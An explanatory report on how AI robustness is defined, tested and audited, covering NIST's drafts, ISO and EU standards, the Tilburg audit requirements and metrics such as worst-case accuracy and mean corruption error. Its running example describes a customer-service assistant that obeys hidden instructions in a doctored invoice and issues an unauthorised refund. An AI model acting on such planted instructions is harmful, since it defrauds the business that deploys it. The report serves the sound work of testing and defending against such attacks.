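# Evaluating the robustness of AI models: metrics and shared testing among developers, governments and third parties

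## What is a robustness evaluation, and who carries it out?

A robustness evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The change may be accidental (a blurred photograph, a misspelt question, a database that stops responding), or someone may introduce it deliberately to make the system misbehave. AI developers evaluate their own products. Government institutes in several countries, universities, non-profit organisations and specialist companies also run these evaluations, usually with less information about the system than its developer has.

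A phone company, for example, might put a customer-service assistant on its website that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies. In the company's tests, the assistant handles "cancel my subscription" correctly almost every time. After launch, one customer types "end my plan" and gets a list of the plans on offer. Another attaches an invoice with an instruction in small print to disregard the refund policy and repay the full amount, and the assistant repays it. The test results were accurate, but the tests didn't cover reworded requests or documents with hostile instructions.

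The company is imaginary. The two phrases come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. The study uses the phrases as an example of a difference in wording that should not change the outcome.

### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. This definition follows *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a Tilburg study of what robustness audits should cover. It requires acceptable behaviour to be specified, which makes it stricter than the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a robust system can "maintain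 its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that NIST's wording leaves open which circumstances count.

Accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right on a fixed set of inputs. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. On those facts alone, the error is a failure of accuracy. It would also be a failure of robustness if the chatbot had answered the same question correctly when it was worded differently.

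Reliability is a broader idea than robustness, and engineers have used it for much longer. Pan and colleagues define it as dependable performance of the intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency (repeating a request gives the same result), robustness, predictability (the system's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety, which they define narrowly as a limit on the damage when something goes wrong. An assistant that fails in one conversation in a hundred by quoting last year's tariff could have the same robustness score as one that fails equally often by deleting the customer's account, and only a measure of safety would distinguish them.

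Capability is what a system can do at its best, and improving it doesn't automatically improve the other properties. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web-research and file-handling tasks and a simulated customer-service desk. Accuracy rose over that period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Larger models tended to be more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The team found it counterintuitive that most models coped well with injected technical faults, such as timeouts, yet varied widely in how much their performance dropped when the instructions were merely reworded.

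### The parts of a robustness claim

Nobody can test the bare statement that an assistant is robust. A robustness claim states that a named system will behave in a certain way, under certain conditions, to a certain standard, and the tester has to fill in each part before starting. For the phone company, two such claims might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part of the claim | Reworded requests | Hostile documents |
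|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant as launched, with its model version, written instructions and refund tool | The same |
| Condition | Customers phrase a cancellation request in any of 20 listed ways | Attached invoices carry instructions from an attacker who knows the refund policy but cannot see inside the model |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant starts the cancellation procedure | The assistant ignores the instructions and applies the policy |
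| Acceptance criterion | Success in at least 95% of conversations under each phrasing | No unauthorised refund in 1,000 attempts |

The acceptance criterion is the result a system must reach for the claim to count as supported. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) call a target (say, the share of requests the assistant handles correctly) robust to a modifier (say, the wording of those requests) if no change in the modifier within a stated range moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. The right tolerance depends on the use. They would allow less for a tool that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

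A tolerance for change differs from a minimum score. Suppose the assistant handles 96% of requests correctly in the original wording and 90% after rewording. It meets a minimum of 90%, but its six-point drop exceeds a tolerance of three points. An assistant that scores 60% both times satisfies any tolerance, even though its accuracy is too low to be useful.

Their definition also requires the assistant to meet the criterion under every change in the range, not just on average. If the assistant succeeds every time under 19 of the 20 phrasings and fails every time under the twentieth, its average is still 95%. A company whose criterion was "95% on average" would pass the assistant, even though customers who used the twentieth phrasing would never be able to cancel.

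### Accident and attack

Ordinary variation is change that nobody designed to cause failure, such as differences in how customers behave. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for customer-service agents, simulates 14 customer behaviours while keeping the underlying details the same. One customer gives a detail only on request, another states the wrong booking and corrects it a turn later, and another keeps asking for a manager. Ordinary variation can have more serious consequences in medicine. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light.

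An adversarial input is one that somebody makes deliberately to produce wrong or forbidden behaviour. For example, adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a mole can lead a model to call the mole malignant with high confidence. Poor light also alters an image, but an attacker constructs this noise to maximise the chance of a wrong prediction, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness under European law, explains.

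The phone company can collect real messages from customers and estimate how often its assistant will fail on them. But a low failure rate on a random sample is little evidence that the assistant can resist an attacker, who searches for one message that works and then sends it again. To test against attacks, the tester has to state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can do and can spend.

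A developer may even conclude from a threat model that attacks don't matter. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) discusses a track detector in an autonomous system and divides its robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and resistance to natural variation such as sensor noise. It lets the developer argue that attacks are irrelevant to this use, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of application approves the argument. The phone company could hardly make the same argument, since anyone with an invoice can attempt an attack.

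The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) interprets Article 15(4) as covering errors, faults and inconsistencies, and Article 15(5) as covering adversarial attacks and poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns). The word "robustness" can still mislead, because its meaning varies. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their robustness scores, whereas *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), in its discussion of Article 15, uses the word for resistance to people who try to subvert a system's safeguards. Two products could therefore both have good "robustness" results without having gone through any of the same tests.

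Success against one kind of attack also doesn't show that a model can resist another. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) put hostile instructions into 100 customer-service conversations across ten scenarios. All the instructions arrived through the chat, and the agents could not open links or retrieve documents. A perfect score would therefore not show how an agent handles a document like the phone company's doctored invoice.

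A good score on one measure may not make good scores on others likely. In work summarised by CSET, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, cancer and land use. It scored accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, recognition of wholly unfamiliar data, the quality of confidence estimates, and resistance to adversarial images. Almost every change in training improved one measure and left the others about the same. For instance, adding edited copies of images to the training set affected results on slightly different data but brought no clear gain in the confidence estimates.

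The exception was starting from a model already trained on other data, which helped broadly but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. Today's language models start from broad training of that sort, so the measures may be more closely correlated than they were in that study, but a tester would have to check that too.

### The model and the system around it

The phone company rented a language model that someone else had trained, wrote instructions for it, connected it to the customer database and gave it a tool for paying refunds. The model is the trained component, and the system is everything the customer deals with. Pan and colleagues give an example of a system failing even though no single part appears to fail. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing.

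So a test of the model alone can make the system look less robust or more robust than it is. A model that obeys hostile text in an invoice does little harm if a separate program checks every refund against the policy. A model that resisted every attack in a chat window may do worse once a company lets it read attachments. Engineers usually test the parts of a complicated product and then test how they fit together. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard on AI testing, warns that this is often difficult with AI, because it is hard to predict how a model will affect the components around it. The law takes some account of the difference between model and system. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, once a model goes into a high-risk product on the market, the AI Act's rules on misuse shift from protecting the model itself to making the deployed system resist manipulation.

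Evidence about a system also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that a new prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects. If the phone company edits its system's instructions, for example, the earlier scores apply only to the previous version.

### Tests, evaluations and audits

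A test follows a fixed, repeatable procedure and produces a measurement. For example, a tester might send the assistant 1,000 reworded requests and count the correct replies. NIST uses evaluation as the broader term, with testing as one way to do it. The phone company's evaluation might also include interviewing call-centre staff about how customers phrase their requests and reading the complaint log.

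An audit is a judgement on whether the available evidence, including test results, supports a claim. An auditor would ask whether the company tested the same version that is on its website, and whether the 1,000 rewordings resemble real messages. The auditor might also ask whether somebody picked the 95% threshold before or after seeing the results.

Organisations do not yet agree on what "evaluation" and "verification" mean. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, separates evaluation (measuring or analysing a system or an organisation) from verification (confirming that a particular claim is true), and its proposed audits involve both. NIST treats verification as a kind of evaluation and uses the word as engineers do, to mean checking a product against its specification. In August 2026, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon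 Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft guide to designing such assessments, and requested comments on how to define these terms. When a company announces an "audit", readers therefore need to check what the auditor did.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers know the most about a model because they have its training data and internals and can test it before anybody else. They want to know what to fix and whether the model is ready for release. They also want to sell it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. NIST notes that developers are unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use the model, while end users know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. The phone company falls between the two because it developed the system but not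 the model.

Government bodies test for public purposes, notably national security. Britain and the United States each set up an institute in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, in the Commerce Department, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Among other things, such bodies test whether a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it giving harmful help or following hostile instructions, hold up against a determined attacker. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' testing with identifying safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

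Independent testers, or third parties, work outside both the developer and government. They may want to compare products, inform buyers or check a developer's claims about its model. They have no product of their own to defend, but their main disadvantage is a lack of access. Some are also more independent than others. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies whose models they tested.

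A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to try 1,000 reworded requests on the phone company's assistant. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate calculations. A white-box tester can therefore calculate which changes to an invoice's text would make the model most likely to issue a forbidden refund, while a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

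*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a further category, outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests. A tester with this access could check whether the test requests had already appeared in the training data, in which case a high score might reflect memory. The types of access do not form a simple ranking, since the paper's comparison of techniques shows that even full white-box access does not allow a tester to evaluate the training data or the development methods.

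Researchers disagree about how much black-box testing can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, and maintains that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. Casper and colleagues are much more doubtful. They argue that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that their choice of inputs biases the result. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Nor can a black-box tester study the model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model without them. Both positions can be right, because a black-box result is good evidence of how the tested version responds to the tested inputs but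 poor evidence that no harmful input exists.

Definitions of white-box access vary. Casper and colleagues place training data under outside-the-box access, while the glossary of Brundage and colleagues includes it in white-box access, so a tester who reports "white-box access" should list what the access included. Few outside testers have had white-box access. Voluntary external audits of the leading private models relied mainly on black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, and Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations two years later.

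## What do the published frameworks ask evaluators to measure?

Several published frameworks offer guidance to evaluators, though none is compulsory in itself. Most give advice on planning a test, recording how it went and reporting the result. They rarely name the changes a system must withstand, and they set no general limit on how often it may fail. The phone company would have to choose and defend its 20 phrasings and 95% threshold itself, because none of the frameworks specifies them.

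### NIST's risk framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the broadest of these documents, is a voluntary guide to managing an AI system's risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It makes "valid and reliable" the base for the other qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety and privacy. A system is valid if evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that NIST uses an engineering definition of reliability, much like that of Pan and colleagues, in which a system must perform "as required" under given conditions.

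The phone company could use that definition to organise its work, but it would still have to decide what "as required" means for a cancellation request and which conditions matter. Owotogbe and colleagues make the same point about the whole framework, which they argue sets important expectations but is not a working specification for a robustness audit.

NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 9 December 2026, titled "SI Risk Management Framework". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's preferred replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". According to gHale (2026), in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, a report for an industrial-security news site, the draft keeps the core attributes and recommendations of the 2023 version and remains voluntary. If so, the new version is unlikely to set pass marks.

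### AI 800-2: automated benchmarks

NIST's draft AI 800-2 comes closer to a test procedure. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. CAISI, the government testing centre within NIST, released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's main audience as technical staff at developers, at companies that deploy AI and at third-party evaluators. The advice is voluntary and draws partly on CAISI's evaluations of leading models with US developers.

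The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, the evaluator defines the objective and selects benchmarks that fit it. The evaluator also decides whether to measure typical behaviour or the worst case, which the draft treats as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments, and has to consider contamination, the possibility that the model was trained on the test questions.

In the second stage, the evaluator designs and runs the test. The draft gives four principles for the design: results should be comparable between models, they should hold outside the test, costs should stay under control, and the set-up should get good performance out of the model. The last principle suits a capability evaluation, but in a robustness evaluation it could hide the weaknesses the tester is looking for. A team that refines its prompt until the model does well will learn little about how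 the model handles prompts from customers who write carelessly. The draft does mention sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator varies a setting to see how much the score changes. It also covers documenting the settings, tracking results over time and looking for bugs in the test.

The third stage is analysis and reporting. Evaluators estimate the uncertainty in a score, which comes partly from the randomness of the model's replies and partly from the choice of test questions. NIST's *New Report* introduced AI 800-3, a separate publication on statistical models for this work. AI 800-2 warns that the usual calculation may miss variation due to prompt format or task conditions. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims.

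Robustness is only a small part of the draft. The introduction says the draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The glossary keeps the NIST definition of robustness that CSET criticised as too open.

The phone company could still use AI 800-2 to design a decent test of reworded requests. The company would write down its objective, build or select a set of rewordings, fix the settings and report the result for each phrasing. The hostile invoices are harder to test because an automated benchmark replays a fixed collection of documents and doesn't search for new ones as an attacker would.

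There is less guidance on that kind of testing. CAISI expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. In November 2026, under its new name CAISSI, it published a draft on "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI help. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Measuring uplift doesn't show whether an assistant will follow instructions in a doctored invoice. The International Network's best-practice document, which NAAIMES (2026) issued in July, doesn't cover red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker.

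Another draft, from November, could at least help the company write its threat model. It classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage at which the attack takes place, and it includes a new index for attacks on agents. NIST (2026) intends it as a common language for later standards and guides. The company would still have to decide how many attempts to allow the hypothetical attacker and what counts as a failure.

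### Objections to AI 800-2

The Princeton comment comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran the agent study. They called the three-stage structure well designed but objected to the emphasis on capability. In their view, NIST had already made reliability fundamental in its risk framework and should now tell evaluators how to measure it. They wanted the final version to list reliability next to capability as a standard objective, and to divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. This four-part division is their own, though they could support it with more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models.

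The Princeton University team's most practical request is to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The team runs each task five times, whereas AI 800-2 treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Suppose two assistants each face ten kinds of request. The first always handles seven of them and always fails the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every kind. After a single run of each request, both are likely to score about seven out of ten. Over five runs, the first assistant still succeeds every time on seven kinds. The second has only a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of succeeding in all five runs on any one kind, so it would probably do so on one or two of the ten. A company using the first assistant could send the three kinds of request it fails to a human, but this wouldn't work for the second, which can fail on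 any kind.

NIST's position is sensible if the aim is an accurate average. With *n* requests and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average score is *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*), where *B* is the variance between requests and *W* is the variance between repeated runs of the same request. For a company running 1,000 conversations, that variance is (*B* + *W*)/1,000 if it tries 1,000 requests once each, and (5*B* + *W*)/1,000 if it tries 200 requests five times each. The first plan is more precise whenever requests differ in difficulty, but it can't show whether the model fails a given request every time or only occasionally. The disagreement is mostly about what AI 800-2 is for. If NIST means its practices to apply to robustness as well as capability, the Princeton researchers have the better case, because an evaluator needs to know how much results vary by chance before attributing a difference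 to a change in wording.

They also wanted benchmarks that let testers vary the wording of a request, the format of the data and the condition of the infrastructure, for instance by making a service time out. They worried about faulty answer keys too, because a wrong key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost all of the agents' predictability scores improved.

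AI 800-2 describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as an emerging practice. The researchers wanted NIST to present it as a precondition for any meaningful safety evaluation of an agent. When they used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this, and the phone company would want to know it before giving its assistant a refund tool. The researchers also asked that claims distinguish between agents supervised by a person and agents that work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but too low for the second.

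A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society groups objected to a different gap in NIST's draft guidance. An evaluator could decide what to measure, follow every later step correctly and never check for discrimination. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) applied the draft to language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering, the practice of directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. NFHA found that the most consequential decisions came in the first stage, where the evaluator decides what to measure.

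The coalition asked for tests of disparate treatment (identical inputs lead to different outputs for members of different protected groups) and disparate impact (outcomes are worse for one group). Disparate treatment is close to a robustness question. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the list of recommended houses, the modifier is the buyer's race, and the tolerance is zero or nearly so. A tester who only swapped the buyer's race in the prompt would miss disparate impact, because a model could give every buyer with the same income the same list and still leave one group worse off.

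NFHA and its co-signatories also wanted stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including monitoring after launch, and advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. Some of these requests came from problems with NFHA's own test. Automated scoring missed invented facts and broken prompt templates, which people found when they read the raw data. NFHA also used a "judge" model to score the answers, and realised that the procedure would stop working if the supplier withdrew that model. These problems are good reasons to combine automated benchmarks with other methods. The coalition repeatedly demanded that NIST "require" particular tests, which is harder to do in a voluntary document, though NIST could recommend them.

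NIST doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either letter. It had said it didn't plan to publish the feedback, so a final version of AI 800-2 would be the first clear sign of which objections it accepted.

### AI 200-2: the TEVV-Athlon

NIST's other recent draft, AI 200-2 (August 2026), starts from an organisation's own question. It sets out the TEVV-Athlon, a method for building a custom assessment of any kind of AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Evaluators test a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft builds an example TEVV-Athlon and gives practical guidance for running one. Comments closed on 6 October.

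The four stages are "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate", as Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, explains. The phone company might go through them like this:

1. It writes down what it needs to know, say whether customers can cancel in their own words and whether a doctored invoice can extract money.
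2. It decides what data would answer those questions and designs the assessment. One Event might be an afternoon in which call-centre staff pose as customers, with a program that generates rewordings as a Tool. The results would feed a Block on how the assistant copes with unfamiliar phrasing.
3. It runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. It works out what the results mean for the decision to launch, including what they leave uncertain.

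Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. In his career assessing technology risk, he has seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The draft itself cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A developer who trains an assistant on the 20 listed phrasings will get an excellent score on them but may learn little about how it handles other phrasings. NIST responds to this problem by combining several methods and testing in real conditions as well as on benchmarks.

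This flexibility has drawbacks that Marks plays down. If two phone companies each build their own TEVV-Athlon, nobody can use the results to tell whose assistant is more robust. A company that wants to avoid finding problems with doctored invoices can also leave them out of its objectives in the first stage and still complete the other three stages correctly. Marks wants managers to ask what the evaluation didn't test, but this helps only if someone outside the project can ask.

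NIST takes the same approach in its 2025 outline of a proposed testing standard. Under the outline, organisations define their own objectives, derive requirements from them and then choose methods. NIST acknowledges that some characteristics are testable in theory but not in practice. (Nobody can try every possible wording of a cancellation request.) NIST calls the proposed standard a "zero draft", a text that it prepares for standards bodies to take up and change. In August 2026 the testing standard was still an outline, although NIST had already published a full draft of a companion text on documentation.

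Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its member developers would be subject to any such guidance, but the request has a technical basis. A tester can list what a refund assistant should do, while no comparable list exists for a general-purpose model.

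### International, European and Singaporean documents

NIST wants its testing standard to fit with those of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. Their 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers the formal methods, in which evaluators try to prove that a network has a property instead of testing it on samples.

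One such property is stability. A model that labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant is stable around a given photograph if it assigns the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a chosen amount, ε. One way to prove this is to pass the whole permitted range of pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and calculate lower and upper bounds on each label's score. If the lower bound for "benign" is above the upper bound for "malignant", no change within the permitted range can alter the label. If the two ranges overlap, the proof fails, but the model may still be stable because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones.

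A proof of this kind covers every change in the range, which sampling cannot do. But the evaluator still chooses ε, and the method suits images much better than conversation, because a pixel's brightness can change by 1%, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The size of today's language models also makes the calculation harder.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to support the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness (the wording reported by Owotogbe and colleagues) but gives no figure. Such standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has published the reference of one, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Until then, developers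 have to argue from the text of the Act that their systems comply.

Singapore's Starter Kit is the most practical of these documents for a business like the phone company, because it covers applications built on language models as well as the models themselves. The version the government released for consultation in 2025 focused on four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The fourth would lead the company to test for hostile instructions. None of the four covers harmless rewording by customers, so the company would need to add that test itself.

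### The 44 Tilburg requirements

To study what robustness audits should cover, Owotogbe and colleagues searched three academic databases and Google Scholar and found 2,890 records. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and kept 606. After reading those in full they kept 88, and a check of research quality left 74. Their independent decisions matched in 96% of cases at the first step and 94% at the second, so the selection didn't depend much on who did the reading.

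To limit irrelevant results, the team searched only for papers that mentioned practitioners as well as interviews or surveys, which they acknowledge could have excluded relevant work. Technical papers on how to measure robustness seldom include interviews, so the search may well have favoured papers about how audits are organised over those about the mathematics of tests.

The team derived 43 requirements in 16 categories from the 74 papers. Several match the parts of a robustness claim. An audit should define the system, the disturbances, the ways of failing and any exclusions, with reasons. It should use standard metrics where they exist and state what result is acceptable. Other requirements go further than the NIST drafts on benchmarks. The auditor should be independent and have enough access to support the conclusion. The audit should check selected failures across data, model, software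 and human users, in case the cause lies outside the model. It should also record whether improving robustness reduces accuracy, fairness or privacy. The assessment should be repeated when the system, its users or the known attacks change.

Between 8 July and 15 August 2026, the team then surveyed practitioners, inviting 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn. Of these, 143 (8.31%) replied, and the team removed 15 responses for inconsistent or meaningless answers. The remaining 128 respondents each rated all 43 requirements on a five-point scale, and 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The team classed a requirement as strongly supported if at least 75% of its ratings showed agreement and its median rating was at least 4. Forty-one requirements met that standard, and the other two were classed as "supported", the next level down.

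The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may care more than most about robustness audits. The statements are also easy to agree with, since few specialists would object to checking data for errors or to a cost-effective audit. Respondents rated each item separately and never had to choose between them, so a small company can't use the results to decide which ten requirements to meet first.

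The written comments may have been more useful than the scores. Of the 586 usable comments, two pointed out that the list omitted parts of the system that somebody else controls. The team added a 44th requirement to cover these parts after the survey, so the 128 respondents never rated it. Auditors should identify the external models, data, software and services on which a system depends, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. The phone company rents its language model, so an audit that ignored the supplier could be out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model.

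Nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real robustness audit. Owotogbe and colleagues measured whether practitioners found them relevant and applicable, and they say this doesn't establish whether the requirements work. A fair trial might have two teams audit the same system, give the requirements to only one of them, and compare the faults each team finds and the hours it spends.

### The frameworks side by side

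| Framework | Robustness metrics named | Pass mark set | Outside testing required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No specific metric | No | No | Voluntary; version 2.0 in draft |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Scores on benchmarks that the evaluator selects | No | No | Voluntary; draft |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Measures that the organisation builds for each assessment | No | No | Voluntary; draft |
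| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Mathematical properties such as stability | No | No | Voluntary; published |
| Singapore Starter Kit (2025 version) | Tests for four risks, including adversarial prompts | No | No | Voluntary |
| Tilburg requirements | Standard metrics where available, without choosing any | No, but the audit must state one | Yes, independent review | Academic proposal |

The acceptable failure rate depends on how a system is used, so a single pass mark would not suit every system. But none of these documents prevents a company from choosing its threshold after seeing the results, and the only one that calls for an independent reviewer has no official standing. A customer can address some of these problems by contract. Before renting its model, the phone company could ask the supplier for results on reworded requests and hostile documents, agree on a failure rate in advance,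 and require a new test whenever the model changes.

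## How is robustness to ordinary variation measured?

A customer who asks a supplier for results on reworded requests may get any of several correct numbers. Suppose the phone company's assistant gets 180 of 200 tasks right in the original wording, or 90%. A tester then rewords every task in five ways. The assistant averages 86% over the rewordings but gets only 140 tasks right in all five. The supplier could truthfully report a loss of 4 percentage points, 96% of the original accuracy retained, or a worst-case score of 70%.

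### Drop, retention and worst case

In this table, *A*₀ is the accuracy in the original wording and *A*₁ is the average accuracy over the rewordings.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | *A*₀ − *A*₁ | 90% − 86% = 4 points |
| Share of accuracy retained | *A*₁ ÷ *A*₀ | 86 ÷ 90 = 96% |
| Worst case, task by task | Tasks right in every rewording ÷ all tasks | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% |

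The drop is the easiest to picture, because it means about four more customers in every hundred fail to get what they asked for. But it is the same four points whether success falls from 90% to 86% or from 20% to 16%, even though the weaker assistant has lost a fifth of its successes. Retention separates the two cases (96% against 80%), but it can make a loss look smaller than it feels to the people who deal with it. When success falls from 90% to 86%, failures rise from 10% to 14% of tasks, so the call centre gets 40% more of them.

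A poor system can also score well on retention, just as it can meet a tolerance for change. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that old, small model a perfect 1.00 for keeping its accuracy under rewording on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its accuracy there was 20.5%, or about five of the 26 tasks. Reports of retention should therefore include the original accuracy.

The drop and the retained share are both based on averages, so they don't show whether the same tasks keep failing. In the example, the assistant attempted five rewordings of each of 200 tasks and failed 140 of the 1,000 attempts. If the same 28 tasks had failed in every rewording, the other 172 would have succeeded every time, and the worst-case score would be 86%. If the failures had fallen on 140 different tasks, the score would be 30%. The failures actually fell on 60 tasks, and the assistant succeeded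 in 160 of its 300 attempts at those tasks, just over half.

Some testers use "worst case" for the lowest score on any single rewording. This makes sense when each rewording applies one pattern to all the tasks, such as putting everything in lower case or adding typing errors. For this assistant, that score would be between 70% and 86%. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, a robust system meets its criterion under every change in the range, so testing for it requires a worst-case measure of one kind or the other. Testers have to report the number of rewordings with either measure, because adding a sixth can lower a worst-case score but never raise it.

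### Repeated runs

Some of the 60 unreliable tasks may have failed for reasons other than their wording, because a language model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot for businesses that gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

The tester can also run the original wording five times to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose the assistant gets 150 tasks right in all five of those runs. The other 50 tasks fail at least once with no change in wording, so most of the 60-task gap between 70% and 100% is probably due to inconsistency. A company that worked only on sensitivity to wording would then probably leave most of that gap in place.

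Researchers use two scores for repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds at least once in *k* runs, and pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all *k*. An assistant with a 70% chance of success on every task would have an expected pass@5 of 99.8% and an expected pass^5 of 17%. Pass@k might suit a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but not a customer who wants a refund and gets only one run.

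### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the classic measure of robustness to ordinary variation, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It is a damaged version of a standard collection of photographs. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) lists ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, which include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Applying each corruption at five severities to 50,000 photographs produces 3.75 million test images.

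The summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For a corruption *c*, let *E*(*s*,*c*) be the model's error rate at severity *s*, and let *B*(*s*,*c*) be the error rate of AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that acts as the yardstick. Then:

CE(*c*) = [*E*(1,*c*) + … + *E*(5,*c*)] ÷ [*B*(1,*c*) + … + *B*(5,*c*)]

mCE = the average of CE(*c*) over the 15 corruptions

A lower score is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the 15 corruptions similar weight, so a few very destructive ones don't dominate the average.

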